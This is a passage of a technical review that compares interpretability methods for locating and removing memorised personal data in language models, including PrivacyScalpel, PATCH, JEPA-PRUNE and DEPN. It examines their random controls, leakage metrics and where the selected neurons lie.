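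The utility scores also look too high. Deleting 87% of a layer's coordinates should severely damage a model, yet accuracy stayed at 55.4% on tests where random guessing would score about 33%. One possible reason is that the edit applies only to the last token. If the benchmark software processes the question and a candidate answer in one pass and adds up the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the edit would barely affect the result. When the model generates text, every new token passes through the edit, so a test of free writing would measure the damage much better.

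### A memory, or any email address

No step in PrivacyScalpel tests whether data is memorised. The probe separates texts with an address from texts without one, and the ranking picks features that are active while the model processes an address, whoever it belongs to. Such features seem to exist. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of autoencoder features, lists one in GPT-2 that an automatic labeller described as "personal identifying information, such as names, addresses, and credit card details".

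Frikha and colleagues removed the test addresses from the data they used to choose the features, so the edit was derived entirely from other people's addresses. It still stopped nearly all the leaks. They then repeated the selection with 1% of the data, or about 15 Enron texts. Zeroing 1,000 features chosen this way left a leakage of 0.05%, compared with 0.03% for the full set. Fifteen texts are probably enough to find features involved in writing an email address, but they can hardly show where the model stores 3,300 other people's addresses.

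The method may therefore work by making the model worse at writing addresses of any kind. Lee and colleagues raise the same objection. Frikha and colleagues do not report whether the edited model can still copy an address from its prompt.

Without using an autoencoder, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, learned one direction per layer that makes a model more likely to write a given type of personal data. They used only text the model itself had generated. In one model, the directions that drew out the largest number of real addresses came from text in which only 25% of the addresses were real. They conclude that memorised and invented addresses share these directions, which also suggests a general signal.

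Subtracting the directions gave partial protection. In a small GPT-Neo model fine-tuned on emails, it reduced the number of real personal data items in 200,000 unprompted texts by 5% to 23%. With prompts optimised to extract personal data, the reduction on one email collection ranged from 15% for email addresses to 67% for phone numbers. On the Enron emails, the same prompts yielded no email addresses or phone numbers after the edit, but the quality of the output also collapsed.

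Features that respond to a type of data suit detection better than deletion. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes on autoencoder features that find personal data in text handled by Rakuten's AI agents. These probes generalised from synthetic to real data much better than other probes did. Such a filter has to detect every email address, so it doesn't matter that the features respond to memorised and invented addresses alike.

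To target recall more directly, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the text in question. For each token they calculate

ωₜ = log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) − log p_ref(xₜ | x₍<t₎)

Both models would assign a high probability to "to" after "For the survey, write", so ω would be near zero there. Only the model trained on the email would assign a high probability to "kestrel", so ω would be large at that token. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive signal. Zhang and colleagues use these positions to learn one direction that detects recall and another that corrects it. During generation, they apply the edit only when the activation along the first direction passes a threshold. They target verbatim passages in general, and they note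 that a high ω at a single token can also come from legitimate learning. Still, a signal based on exposure to the text is closer to what a deletion request needs than one based on whether the text contains an email address.

### Random directions of the same size

Steering can also reduce recall without any targeting. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, asked Gemma-2-9B for the opening lines of 40 well-known novels while steering it along randomly chosen autoencoder features. Strong steering made the model recite much less, whether they added or subtracted the feature, and they could not identify any particular feature that mattered. Steering made the output's perplexity 1.9 times as high on average.

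Lee and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with personal data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on synthetic clinical notes that end with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They trained top-k autoencoders at three depths in each model, about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way up. With four types of data, there are 36 combinations of model, layer and data type.

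For each combination they selected one feature. They started with features that were strongly active near the personal data and kept the one whose suppression lowered the log-probability of the true value most, using ten patients. They then tested it on 50 others, with nine prompt formats that included Korean labels and JSON. The edit changes the activation h at token t to

h′ = h + α·z·d

where z is the activation of the feature, d is its decoder direction and α is −2. An α of −1 would cancel the feature's contribution, so −2 reverses it. The random control replaces d with a random direction and keeps the size of the change the same at every token.

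An edit had to meet four conditions. The average log-probability of the true tokens had to fall by at least 0.3, which lowers their typical probability by about a quarter. The sum of the log₂ of each token's rank had to rise by at least 1 bit. On each of these two measures, the selected feature's effect also had to be at least five times that of the random direction.

By log-probability alone, 17 of the 36 edits looked successful. Only one met all four conditions. Of the other 16, 13 moved both scores far enough but did not beat the random direction by a factor of five on both. In seven of those 13, the random direction lowered the log-probability more than the selected feature did. One edit lowered the log-probability but did not raise the rank score enough, and two actually improved the rank of the true tokens, which makes them easier to extract. These are some of the results:

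| Model, layer and data | Log-probability, feature | Log-probability, random | Rank score (bits), feature | Rank score (bits), random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16, names | −1.06 | −0.001 | +1.47 | +0.01 |
| Llama, layer 8, names | −4.57 | −1.97 | +6.14 | +2.82 |
| Llama, layer 8, phone numbers | −1.95 | −0.17 | +14.42 | +4.22 |
| Gemma, layer 20, names | −2.81 | −7.52 | +4.81 | +12.91 |
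| Qwen, layer 18, patient IDs | −0.41 | −0.07 | −0.44 | +0.72 |

The factor of five is arbitrary, but the result doesn't depend on it. Three edits pass with a factor of two, and the same single edit passes with a factor of ten as with five. The fixed α matters little in the clearest cases. Lee and colleagues varied it from −1 to −5 for three of the edits, and in Gemma's layer 20 the random direction remained stronger throughout that range.

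### Two ways to fail

Lee and colleagues describe two patterns among the failures, which can occur together. In the first, a random direction has a larger effect than the selected feature, as in Gemma's layer 20. For names, this happened with all 50 patients.

A random direction may be an unfair control, because it may push the activation somewhere it never goes in normal use and so cause more disruption than a realistic change of the same size. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second control on four of the edits, replacing the selected direction with the decoder directions of 20 other features from the same autoencoder. In Gemma's layer 20, all 20 suppressed names more than the selected feature did. In Llama's layer 8, where the selected feature had outperformed the first control, 14 of the 20 did.

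The second pattern is that the selection procedure picks the same feature for all four types of data. This happened in three of the nine autoencoders, and none of the 12 resulting edits met all the conditions. In Llama's layer 8, the shared feature was about equally active for every type, but suppressing it lowered the log-probability of names by 4.57 and that of the other types by about 1.96. Lee and colleagues argue that a general marker of personal data would not produce such a difference. The random directions weaken this argument because they also affected the four types unequally. In the same layer, they lowered the log-probability of patient IDs by 2.05 and that of phone numbers by only 0.17. Some types of data may be easier to disturb than others.

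### The one edit that passed

The successful edit suppresses a single feature in layer 16 of Llama and affects names. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect, and none of the 20 directions from the same autoencoder had an effect nearly as large as the edit's. The edit worked in all nine prompt formats. It also left the model's other abilities intact, with scores on two medical tests and MMLU rising by up to one point. Two of the failed edits, in Gemma's layer 20 and Qwen's layer 18, lowered scores on the same tests by between 12 and 34 points. On MedQA, a medical licensing exam with four options per question, Qwen fell from 57.0% to 23.5%, about the level of guessing.

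This is good evidence that a feature's effect can depend on its direction and not only on the size of the change. The privacy protection is weak, however, because a rise of 1.47 bits makes the product of the ranks of a name's tokens only about 2.8 times as large. A name whose tokens all ranked first would still be near the top of the list.

It isn't evidence of an erased memory either, because Lee and colleagues checked that none of the names, IDs, phone numbers or email addresses in the test occurred in the fine-tuning data. The model could not have memorised these patients from the clinical notes, so the feature must help it write names in such contexts more generally. The 35 failures also involved details absent from the fine-tuning data, so the study can't show whether autoencoder features hold memorised records.

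The study by Lee and colleagues also does not test PrivacyScalpel directly. They edited one feature at a time, wherever it was active, while Frikha and colleagues zeroed up to thousands of features at the last token. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that editing several features might work better. They also used one size of autoencoder, three layers per model, synthetic records and models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and they did not run extraction attacks. Some of their autoencoders reconstructed activations at personal data poorly. All of them explained over 98.8% of the variance on ordinary notes, but in the deepest layer tested in Llama and in Qwen, the reconstruction error at personal data was 36% to 39% of the activation's length. Frikha and colleagues report no random control. A suitable one would zero 2,000 other features with the same total activation.

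### The mediation study

In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues used log-probability both to choose features and to evaluate them, which they admit is partly circular. They therefore ran a second study based on causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through one component. For each of the 36 combinations, they chose five features by how often the features were active just before the personal data. They tested each feature on 50 pairs of texts, for a total of 9,000 runs.

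The two texts in a pair are identical except that the second contains another value, such as a different email address. The total effect TE is how much higher the model's log-probability is for the original value than for the replacement. The researchers then zeroed the feature at the token before the value and measured the difference again. If NIE is the difference that remains, the share of the effect that passes through the feature is

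1 − NIE/TE

(NIE stands for "natural indirect effect", which usually means the part of an effect that passes through the component, not the part left over.) For each feature, they made a change of matching size in a random direction, and called the two indistinguishable if the remaining effects were within a factor of two of each other. This was true of 146 of the 150 features with a measurable total effect (97.3%).

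That figure is weaker evidence against the features than it appears. For email addresses in Gemma, the total effect was 2.58. On average, 2.50 remained after zeroing a feature and 2.57 after the random change. Zeroing a feature therefore removed about 3% of the effect, and the random change about 0.2%. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, these results are indistinguishable, although zeroing a feature removed more than ten times as much. To be distinguishable, a single feature would have had to remove about half the effect. The study does show that hardly any single feature accounts for a large share of it.

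Lee and colleagues interpret a large total effect as a sign of memorisation. They found a large effect for email addresses in all three models (2.47 to 3.56), almost no effect for phone numbers, and no effect in the expected direction for patient IDs. Since the fine-tuning data contained none of these values, guessing is a better explanation. The synthetic email addresses, unlike the phone numbers and IDs, are built from the patients' names, so a model that has read the name can predict the original address much better than a replacement.

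The features chosen by activity and those chosen by log-probability did not overlap in any of the 36 combinations, and few from either group passed their tests. Lee and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding good candidates. They suggest tracing the circuits behind a leak instead of picking features by correlation. *PATCH* (Hughes, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) applies circuit tracing to personal data.

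## Locating leakage by comparing prompts or models

A feature that is active on every email address can't show which addresses a model has memorised. Comparing two runs of the model that differ only in the personal data can narrow the search. The parts that handle grammar or document layout should behave much the same in both runs, and any parts that behave differently must depend on the personal data.

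The choice of comparison determines what this isolates. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each token much as Zhang and colleagues do, by how much higher its log-probability is under the model than under a reference. If the reference gives every token the same probability, everything the model has learned counts as memorisation, including grammar. If the reference is a general language model, grammar cancels out but knowledge of the subject still counts. *TRAP* trains the model and its reference in the same way on different halves of the same records, so whatever the halves have in common, such as the usual form of an office address, cancels out. It uses the score during training to discourage memorisation.

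PATCH and JEPA-PRUNE use comparisons to find parts to remove from a model that has already memorised its data. PATCH, by Hughes and colleagues, compares two prompts in the same model. JEPA-PRUNE, by Shaaban and Elmahallawy, adds a second model that has never seen the personal data.

### Scoring the connections in a circuit

PATCH edits the connections between a model's components rather than individual neurons. Researchers who study circuits usually treat each attention head and each feed-forward layer as a node. Every node takes as input the residual stream, which is the sum of all earlier nodes' outputs, so an edge runs from each node to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. A circuit is a small set of edges that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task.

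The direct way to test an edge uses a pair of prompts. Suppose one ends with "write to Ilse Varkonda at" and the other has a different name in the same place. The researcher runs the first prompt but makes one edge carry the value it had on the second. If the model no longer favours "kestrel", that edge matters. Testing every edge like this would take tens of thousands of runs, so researchers estimate all the effects together from gradients. For an edge from node u to node v,

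score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

zᵤ is the output of u on the true prompt, and z′ᵤ is its output on the substituted one. L is a loss that rises as the model's preference for the true answer weakens, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v.

For example, suppose u writes (2, 1) for Ilse Varkonda and (0, 1) for the other name, and the gradient is (−0.3, 0.8). The score is (−2)(−0.3) + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the loss should rise by about 0.6 if the edge carries the substituted value. The loss is more sensitive to the second entry, but that entry is the same for both names, so it adds nothing to the score. The comparison therefore filters out computation that doesn't depend on the name.

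As in DEPN, a gradient taken at a single point can be close to zero even when a part of the model matters. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several (usually five) blends of the two prompts. They call the method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

They then check the circuit by running the true prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the substituted prompt. If b is the whole model's preference for the true answer on the true prompts, b′ its preference on the substituted prompts, and m the preference that the circuit alone produces, then

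faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

A score of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference. If b is 5, b′ is 1 and m is 4, faithfulness is 0.75.

### How PATCH selects and cuts edges

Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned six models, ranging from 117 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on the European court cases. An automatic tagger marked names, locations and what the researchers call "race", which includes nationalities and religious groups. For each type, they took 1,000 passages and made a copy of each with the marked item replaced. In one pair, "arrested in Berlin" becomes "arrested in New York", and in another, a Romanian national becomes a Turkish one.

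PATCH scores the edges with EAP-IG separately for each of three types of personal data and keeps those at or above the 95th or 99th percentile. It then ablates the edges that appear in all three sets, replacing what each edge carries with zero or an average. This assumes that different types of personal data leak through common pathways.

The pairs don't isolate personal data as well as the method requires. In one example, "Mr. John Smith" becomes "Mr. Heidi Smith", so an edge that carries a person's gender could get a high score. The comparison also doesn't test for memorisation. A model has to distinguish John from Heidi even in text it has never seen, and the edges it uses for this will differ between the two prompts whether or not it has memorised either person. Hughes and colleagues did not restrict the pairs to passages that leak.

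Cutting an edge is also more awkward than zeroing a neuron. The paper describes it as setting an edge weight to zero, but a transformer has no separate weight for each edge, because each node receives a single sum of earlier nodes' outputs. To cut the edge from u to v exactly, the software has to subtract u's output from v's input without changing the input to any other node directly. This normally requires extra computation each time the model runs.

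### What the circuits have in common

The circuits passed the faithfulness test, with scores above 0.75 for every model and type of data. In GPT2-Medium, many of the influential attention heads were in layers 14 to 16. In the two Qwen3 models, layer 0 and one head in layer 11 stood out. The table shows how much the high-scoring parts overlap. Overlap is the number of parts that two sets share divided by the number that occur in either:

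| Model | Edges, names and locations | Edges, names and race | Edges, locations and race | Nodes, range over the three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 39% | 48% | 38% | 77–88% |
| GPT2-Medium | 23% | 26% | 24% | 66–72% |
| GPT2-Large | 30% | 24% | 24% | 65–70% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50% | 41% | 41% | 54–62% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25% | 24% | 49% | 87–96% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44% | 40% | 40% | 82–84% |

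Hughes and colleagues describe the edge overlap as minimal and conclude that each type of data has its own pathways through largely the same nodes. They suggest this is why switching off neurons to protect one type of data can expose another.

But an edge overlap of 23% is well above chance, since two random selections of 5% of a model's edges would overlap by less than 3%. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different language tasks in GPT-2 Small and found that the edges of circuits for unrelated tasks often overlapped by 5% to 15%, while those for close variants of one task overlapped by about 40%. By that standard, the circuits for names, locations and race in the same model, which overlap by 38% to 48%, are about as similar as those for variants of one task.

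The overlaps also need a baseline from repeated measurement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for the same circuit many times, resampling the task's data each time. On average, two of the resulting circuits overlapped by only 56%. Some of the difference between PATCH's circuits for names and for locations is therefore probably sampling noise. Running PATCH on two separate samples of 1,000 names would show how much.

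Sentence structure could account for more of the difference. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) gave GPT-2 Small the same grammar task in several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Court records mention people, places and nationalities in different kinds of sentence, so PATCH may partly be comparing sentence structures.

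The circuits still have some meaning. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits found with different reasonable settings varied less than random circuits of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 against 0.42. But EAP-IG is only a rough guide to which edges are necessary. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), it needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges for a faithful circuit as ACDC, a slower method that tests edges by direct intervention. A PATCH edit may therefore cut a fair number of edges that have little to do with the leak.

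### PATCH's results

To measure leakage, Hughes and colleagues gave each model an empty prompt 10,000 times and collected the personal data in its output. They excluded anything the original model had produced before fine-tuning. Recall is the share of the personal data in the training set that this attack recovers. PATCH lowered it from 8.5% to 1.2% on GPT2-Medium and from about 11% to 1.8% on GPT2-Large. Perplexity stayed within about one point of its original value, rising from about 9 to 10 on GPT2-Medium.

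A table in the paper gives GPT2-Medium's original recall as 6.97%, with a spread of 1.46 points across runs. The abstract gives the largest reduction in recall as 65%, but the results section gives 80% to 86% across the models. The reduction is large by any of these figures, but its exact size is uncertain.

Precision, the share of the personal data the model writes that is real, also fell by 40% to 90% after the PATCH edit. If the model had merely written names less often, its recall would have fallen but its precision would have stayed about the same.

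PATCH also reduced recall in models fine-tuned with differential privacy, to below 1% in every case. On GPT2-Large, however, precision rose to about 80%, from 42% with differential privacy alone. An attacker would therefore extract little personal data from that model, but most of it would be correct.

The experiments have no random control, so we can't tell how much of the protection comes from the choice of edges. A suitable control would cut the same number of random edges, preferably between the same layers.

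Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, did test random edges in a related experiment. They used GPT-Neo-125M and 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it reproduces exactly. They cut each passage off where the model was about to depart from the memorised text, then compared a prompt that continued with the memorised token with one that continued with the model's own choice. A circuit of 14 edges, 0.04% of the total, accounted for nearly all the difference, while random circuits accounted for almost none of it.

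On the Enron emails, making the same 14 edges carry values from the substituted prompts also cut the model's accuracy at predicting memorised tokens, from 86.4% to 20.5%. The two prompts in each pair differ only in their last token, so the circuit may just carry the identity of that token into the network, rather than control the recall of memorised text in general. Lasy and colleagues were also sceptical of such a small circuit.

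Their circuits worked when the researchers replaced activations with those from the paired prompt, but did poorly when they used zeros or averages. This matters for PATCH because it uses paired prompts to choose its edges and then cuts them with zeros or averages, so an edge that matters in the comparison may have a different effect when cut. Hughes and colleagues found no consistent difference between zeros and averages, and the better percentile threshold also varied from model to model.

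### A second model without the personal data

JEPA-PRUNE again works on neurons, in both the feed-forward layers and attention. Shaaban and Elmahallawy fine-tune models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter, a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to each weight matrix. This makes it easy to build two models on the same base. The private model's adapter is trained on the original records, and the public model's adapter is trained on the same records with invented values in place of the personal data, so that "Parker" becomes "Tavomi" and "4:56 PM" becomes "7:31 PM".

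The public model learns from two versions of each record, one with these invented values and one with the marker "MASK" in their place. If h is the model's internal state at the last token of a record, its training loss is

L = L_LM + λ(1 − cos(P(h_invented), h_masked))

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, computed on the version with invented values. In the second term, P is a simple trainable map and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. This term trains the model to represent a record similarly whatever names it contains. The idea comes from the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), after which JEPA-PRUNE is named.

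The developer then uses the ranking test, with 50 candidate names per record, to find up to 100 records that the private model leaks and the base model does not. For each such record x, a third version x₀ has labels such as "FIRSTNAME" in place of the personal data. The public model reads x₀, and its final state becomes the reference, h_ref. The private model reads both x and x₀, and for each the method calculates the distance from the reference:

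J(z) = 1 − cos(h_private(z), h_ref), for z = x and z = x₀

A neuron's contribution C(z) is the amount by which this distance would shrink if the neuron were zero. Shaaban and Elmahallawy estimate it with 20-step integrated gradients. A neuron with a large C(x) pushes the private model away from a model that has never seen the names, but it may do the same on the version with labels, in which case its effect has nothing to do with names. The specificity score corrects for this:

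S = (C(x) − C(x₀)) / (|C(x)| + |C(x₀)| + ε)

Here ε is the median of |C(x)| + |C(x₀)| over all neurons. Suppose it is 0.01:

| Neuron | C(x) | C(x₀) | Difference | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

Ranking by the difference alone would put A above B, although A contributes almost as much when the text contains no names. The score puts B far ahead, and ε keeps a negligible neuron such as C from scoring high. JEPA-PRUNE flags a neuron if its contribution C(x) is positive and its score is at least a tenth of the highest score for that record. It then zeroes the neurons flagged most often across all records.

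The control has a weakness similar to the one in PATCH. It compares a real name with a label, so a neuron that responds to any human name could pass. Replacing the memorised name with an ordinary name that is not in the training data would be a stricter test.

It is also unclear how much the second model contributes. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tried several public models as the reference, but they did not try running the private model itself on the labelled text, which would avoid the second round of fine-tuning. When they used the standard reference to prune 0.8% of Gemma-2-2B's neurons, the private model still ranked the true name first in 9.3% of records. The figure was 14.3% with a reference trained only on masked text, without the second loss term. But it was 14.6% when they kept that term and doubled λ, so the standard reference's advantage may not be reliable.

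### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The clearest results are for Gemma-2-2B with 1.6% of its neurons pruned, or 4,686. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested the court cases and ai4privacy, a collection of synthetic texts with labelled personal data. They drew 10,240 samples from an empty prompt and counted the distinct training names in them, and they also ran the ranking test on 301 masked names. The random control removed as many neurons from the same layers. Perplexity is relative to the unpruned model:

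| Data | Pruning | Names extracted | True name ranked first | Perplexity, new records | Perplexity, training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai4privacy | None | 474 | 40.9% | 1 | 1 |
| | Random | 489 | 21.6% | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| | JEPA-PRUNE | 59 | 8.6% | 0.86 | 1.93 |
| Court cases | None | 126 | 48.5% | 1 | 1 |
| | Random | 80 | 40.2% | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| | JEPA-PRUNE | 9 | 26.2% | 1.16 | 1.43 |

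JEPA-PRUNE removed seven in eight of the extractable names in ai4privacy, while random pruning slightly increased their number. This gap over a random control is much larger than the one DEPN achieved on BERT.

However, most of that reduction seems to come from the model generating fewer names of any kind. Precision on ai4privacy barely changed, going from 8.0% to 8.7%, so the names it does generate are real about as often as before. If the 474 real names made up 8.0% of all the distinct names in the samples, the unpruned model generated about 5,900 distinct names, compared with about 675 after pruning.

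The ranking test is better evidence that the edit weakens memories. If the edit only made the model less likely to write names in general, it would affect all 50 candidates and shouldn't push the true name out of first place. On ai4privacy, the share of true names ranked first fell from 40.9% to 8.6%, and random pruning produced only about 60% of that drop. On the court cases, the pruned model still ranked the true name first in over a quarter of records, compared with 2% by chance, so an attacker with a list of suspects would still learn a lot from it.

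The perplexity results support the same conclusion. On ai4privacy, the pruned model became better at predicting new records and much worse at predicting the ones it was trained on, as we would expect if pruning had removed memorised text. But this text was not mainly personal data. Perplexity on training records rose by a factor of 1.93 across all tokens, and still rose by a factor of 1.91 when Shaaban and Elmahallawy left out all the personal data. The pruned neurons seem to support recall of whole records, including the names in them.

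A membership inference test, used to distinguish training records from new ones, supports this reading. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training record above a random new one, fell from 0.95 to 0.78 after JEPA-PRUNE but only to 0.92 after random pruning.

Pruning these neurons also protects people whose records weren't used to find them. The ranking test used 301 such records, and pruning guided by only ten leaked records cut the share of names ranked first on ai4privacy from 40.9% to 12.6%. As with PrivacyScalpel, which needed only about 15 texts, the edit must affect something the model uses to recall many people's data. Different sets of neurons can give similar protection, since pruning guided by 50 leaked records worked about as well as pruning guided by 100, though the two sets had only about half their neurons in common.

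### Where random pruning does about as well

The same method gives much weaker results on Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows how often the model ranked the true name first, with perplexity on new records relative to the unpruned model. Before pruning, the shares were 12.0% on ai4privacy, 26.6% on the court cases and 35.2% on Yelp reviews:

| Data | Neurons pruned | Ranked first, random | Perplexity, random | Ranked first, JEPA-PRUNE | Perplexity, JEPA-PRUNE |
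|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai4privacy | 0.8% | 10.3% | 1.04 | 6.0% | 1.15 |
| | 1.6% | 6.0% | 1.11 | 4.7% | 1.79 |
| | 3.2% | 3.7% | 1.48 | 3.0% | 5.44 |
| Court cases | 0.8% | 24.9% | 1.07 | 23.6% | 1.13 |
| | 1.6% | 25.3% | 1.21 | 8.6% | 5.16 |
| | 3.2% | 21.3% | 1.18 | 4.7% | 27.4 |
| Yelp | 0.8% | 31.9% | 1.05 | 4.0% | 55.3 |
| | 1.6% | 31.6% | 1.12 | 4.7% | 12.5 |
| | 3.2% | 25.9% | 1.33 | 1.7% | 46.9 |

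JEPA-PRUNE always lowers the share more than random pruning of the same number of neurons. But it also damages the model more, so a fair comparison should hold perplexity steady. On ai4privacy, pruning 1.6% of neurons at random gives the same 6.0% share as pruning 0.8% with JEPA-PRUNE, at slightly lower perplexity. On the court cases, JEPA-PRUNE is about level with random pruning at 0.8%. Its large gains at 1.6% come with perplexity five times as high, so the pruning has damaged far more than the model's memory of names.

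The Yelp results are stranger because the larger edit raised perplexity less. Perplexity rose to 55 times its original level after Shaaban and Elmahallawy's 0.8% edit, but to only 12.5 times after their 1.6% edit, which removed the same neurons plus others from the same ranking. Removing the first set must have upset a balance that removing the others partly restored. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edit removes a self-contained store of names.

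Much smaller edits look better. On ai4privacy, pruning 125 of Llama's 163,840 neurons lowered the share from 12.0% to 7.0% and raised perplexity by less than 1%. Pruning ten times as many neurons at random left the share at 10.3%. Shaaban and Elmahallawy do not report a random control with 125 neurons, and the difference between 12.0% and 7.0% is 15 records out of 301. All their random controls use a single seed, so how much the results vary between random choices is unknown.

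Model size does not fully explain these differences. With 1.6% of neurons pruned, Mistral-7B's share on ai4privacy fell from 49.2% to 6.6%, and the model predicted new records better than before. Random pruning reduced the share only to 29.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, the share fell from 12.3% to 6.0%, compared with 10.3% for random pruning. The method seems to work best where the model has memorised the most. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B, larger adapters memorised more names, and pruning removed a larger fraction of the leakage.

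### Other types of data, and what each method needs

All of this pruning used names to choose the neurons, and it left other personal data largely exposed. Shaaban and Elmahallawy pruned 1,000 of Llama-3.2-1B's neurons and ran the ranking test on other types of data in ai4privacy. The share of true items ranked first fell from 12.0% to 5.3% for people's names, but only from 15.5% to 13.3% for locations and from 33.9% to 33.6% for organisations. A developer would have to repeat the search with leaked records for each type. The result does show that an edit of this size doesn't simply damage the model's recall of everything. PATCH instead cuts only edges that score highly for all three of its data types, so it may miss edges that matter for only one.

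Both methods need the original records with the personal data marked. For the court cases, both teams used the automatic tagger Flair, which Hughes and colleagues describe as about 86% accurate. Any name Flair misses stays in the text that trains JEPA-PRUNE's public model, so that model is no longer free of personal data. A company that has deleted its fine-tuning records, or that uses a model someone else fine-tuned, can't apply either method as published.

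JEPA-PRUNE also needs a second fine-tuning run for the public model. This run takes fairly little compute with LoRA and 5,000 records. PATCH doesn't need it, but its circuit discovery takes so much compute that Hughes and colleagues tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters.

For personal data memorised during pretraining, a second model would be much harder to obtain. JEPA-PRUNE's two adapters share a base model, so both contain anything the base model has memorised. A reference model without that data would require another pretraining run. PATCH's pairs of prompts would still work, but Hughes and colleagues tested them only on leakage that fine-tuning had added.

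## Where the located neurons lie and whether they hold the memory

A localisation method produces a list of neurons, and the list shows which layers and components they come from. If a model kept each record in a particular place, different methods should lead to roughly the same places. The published results differ a lot:

| Method | Model and data | Units searched | Where the chosen units lie |
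|---|---|---|---|
| DEPN | BERT, Enron emails | Feed-forward | Mostly in layers 10–12 of 12 |
| Chen and colleagues' masks | GPT-Neo, Enron emails and court cases | Feed-forward and attention | Almost evenly across layers, mostly feed-forward |
| JEPA-PRUNE | Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ai4privacy | Feed-forward and attention | 57% and 74% in the first half |
| JEPA-PRUNE | The same models, court cases | Feed-forward and attention | 78% and 67% in the second half |
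| REVS | OLMo-7B, books and web pages | Feed-forward | 48% of edits in the last quarter |
| Hakimi and colleagues' rewriting | The same model and passages | Feed-forward | 84–91% of edits in the last quarter |

### What each method found

Wu and colleagues ran DEPN on BERT at several stages of fine-tuning. After one epoch, about 40% of the privacy neurons were in the top layer. The share in what the paper calls deep layers reached 60% by the third epoch and 80% by the sixth, then hardly changed. Most of the privacy neurons were in the top three layers, which contain a quarter of all the neurons searched. DEPN searches only feed-forward neurons, so it could not have found a role for attention.

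Chen and colleagues also searched the query, key and value parts of attention, which determine what moves between positions. The privacy neurons they found were spread almost evenly over GPT-Neo's layers, except for a dip at layer 3, and the proportion of privacy neurons was much higher in the feed-forward parts than in attention. Neurons for different types of personal data were distributed similarly over the layers, but overlapped much less than those for two sets of dates. Masks trained on randomly chosen text overlapped even less.

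Where the neurons selected by JEPA-PRUNE lie depends on the data. Shaaban and Elmahallawy examined the 9,437 neurons (1.6% of those searched) that it selected in each of two 32-layer models. On ai4privacy, these neurons were most common in layer 1 and layers 10 to 14. On the court cases, they were most common in layers 20 to 23 of Mistral-7B and layers 26 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. Attention units made up 35% to 41% of the selected neurons on ai4privacy and 28% to 30% on the court cases. Only 22% of the units searched were attention units, so JEPA-PRUNE selected them more often than chance would.

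Shaaban and Elmahallawy also tried pruning one component at a time on ai4privacy, with a smaller budget of 0.61% of the neurons. Before pruning, Mistral-7B ranked the true name first in 49.2% of records. This fell to 11.6% when they pruned only feed-forward neurons, 16.9% when they pruned only attention units, and 9.6% when they pruned both, with attention units making up 51% of those pruned. Pruning either component alone therefore stopped most of the recall. We would expect this if recall needs both components, so it doesn't show which one holds the names.

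### Why the results differ

The choice of method affects which layers are edited. The clearest evidence comes from Hakimi and colleagues, who ran their own method and REVS on the same model, OLMo-7B, with the same passages and target tokens. When their method edited one token per passage, 84% of its edits fell in the last eight of the model's 32 layers, compared with 48% for REVS.

Hakimi and colleagues' method considers a layer only if its output, multiplied by the unembedding, gives the target token a high score. Geva and colleagues had found that such scores predict the next word mainly in the upper layers. A method that selects for direct support for a token will therefore tend to find it near the output, even if the model recognised the passage in a much earlier layer. DEPN's scores also count indirect effects, so this explains less well why the neurons it locates are concentrated in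 BERT's top layers.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy used the same procedure and models on both datasets, so something about the data must explain why JEPA-PRUNE chose early layers on one and late layers on the other. However, ai4privacy and the court cases differ in too many ways to say what. Chen and colleagues also used court cases and didn't find a concentration in late layers, but they averaged their results over several datasets, which can hide such differences. For example, averaging the two results for Llama-3.1-8B puts 53% of the neurons in the first half of the layers, which looks almost even.

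Architecture may explain some of the remaining differences. BERT fills in blanks using the text on both sides, while the other models predict the next token from the text before it. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results on the same data, but their designs are very similar.

It is harder to judge whether planted and organic memories lie in different places, because none of these studies compares planted and organic copies of similar data in one model with one method. DEPN found neurons closer to the top of BERT as fine-tuning went on, so their position depends on how thoroughly the model has learned the data. Memories from pretraining could be distributed differently.

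### Involved in recall, specific to a record, or holding it

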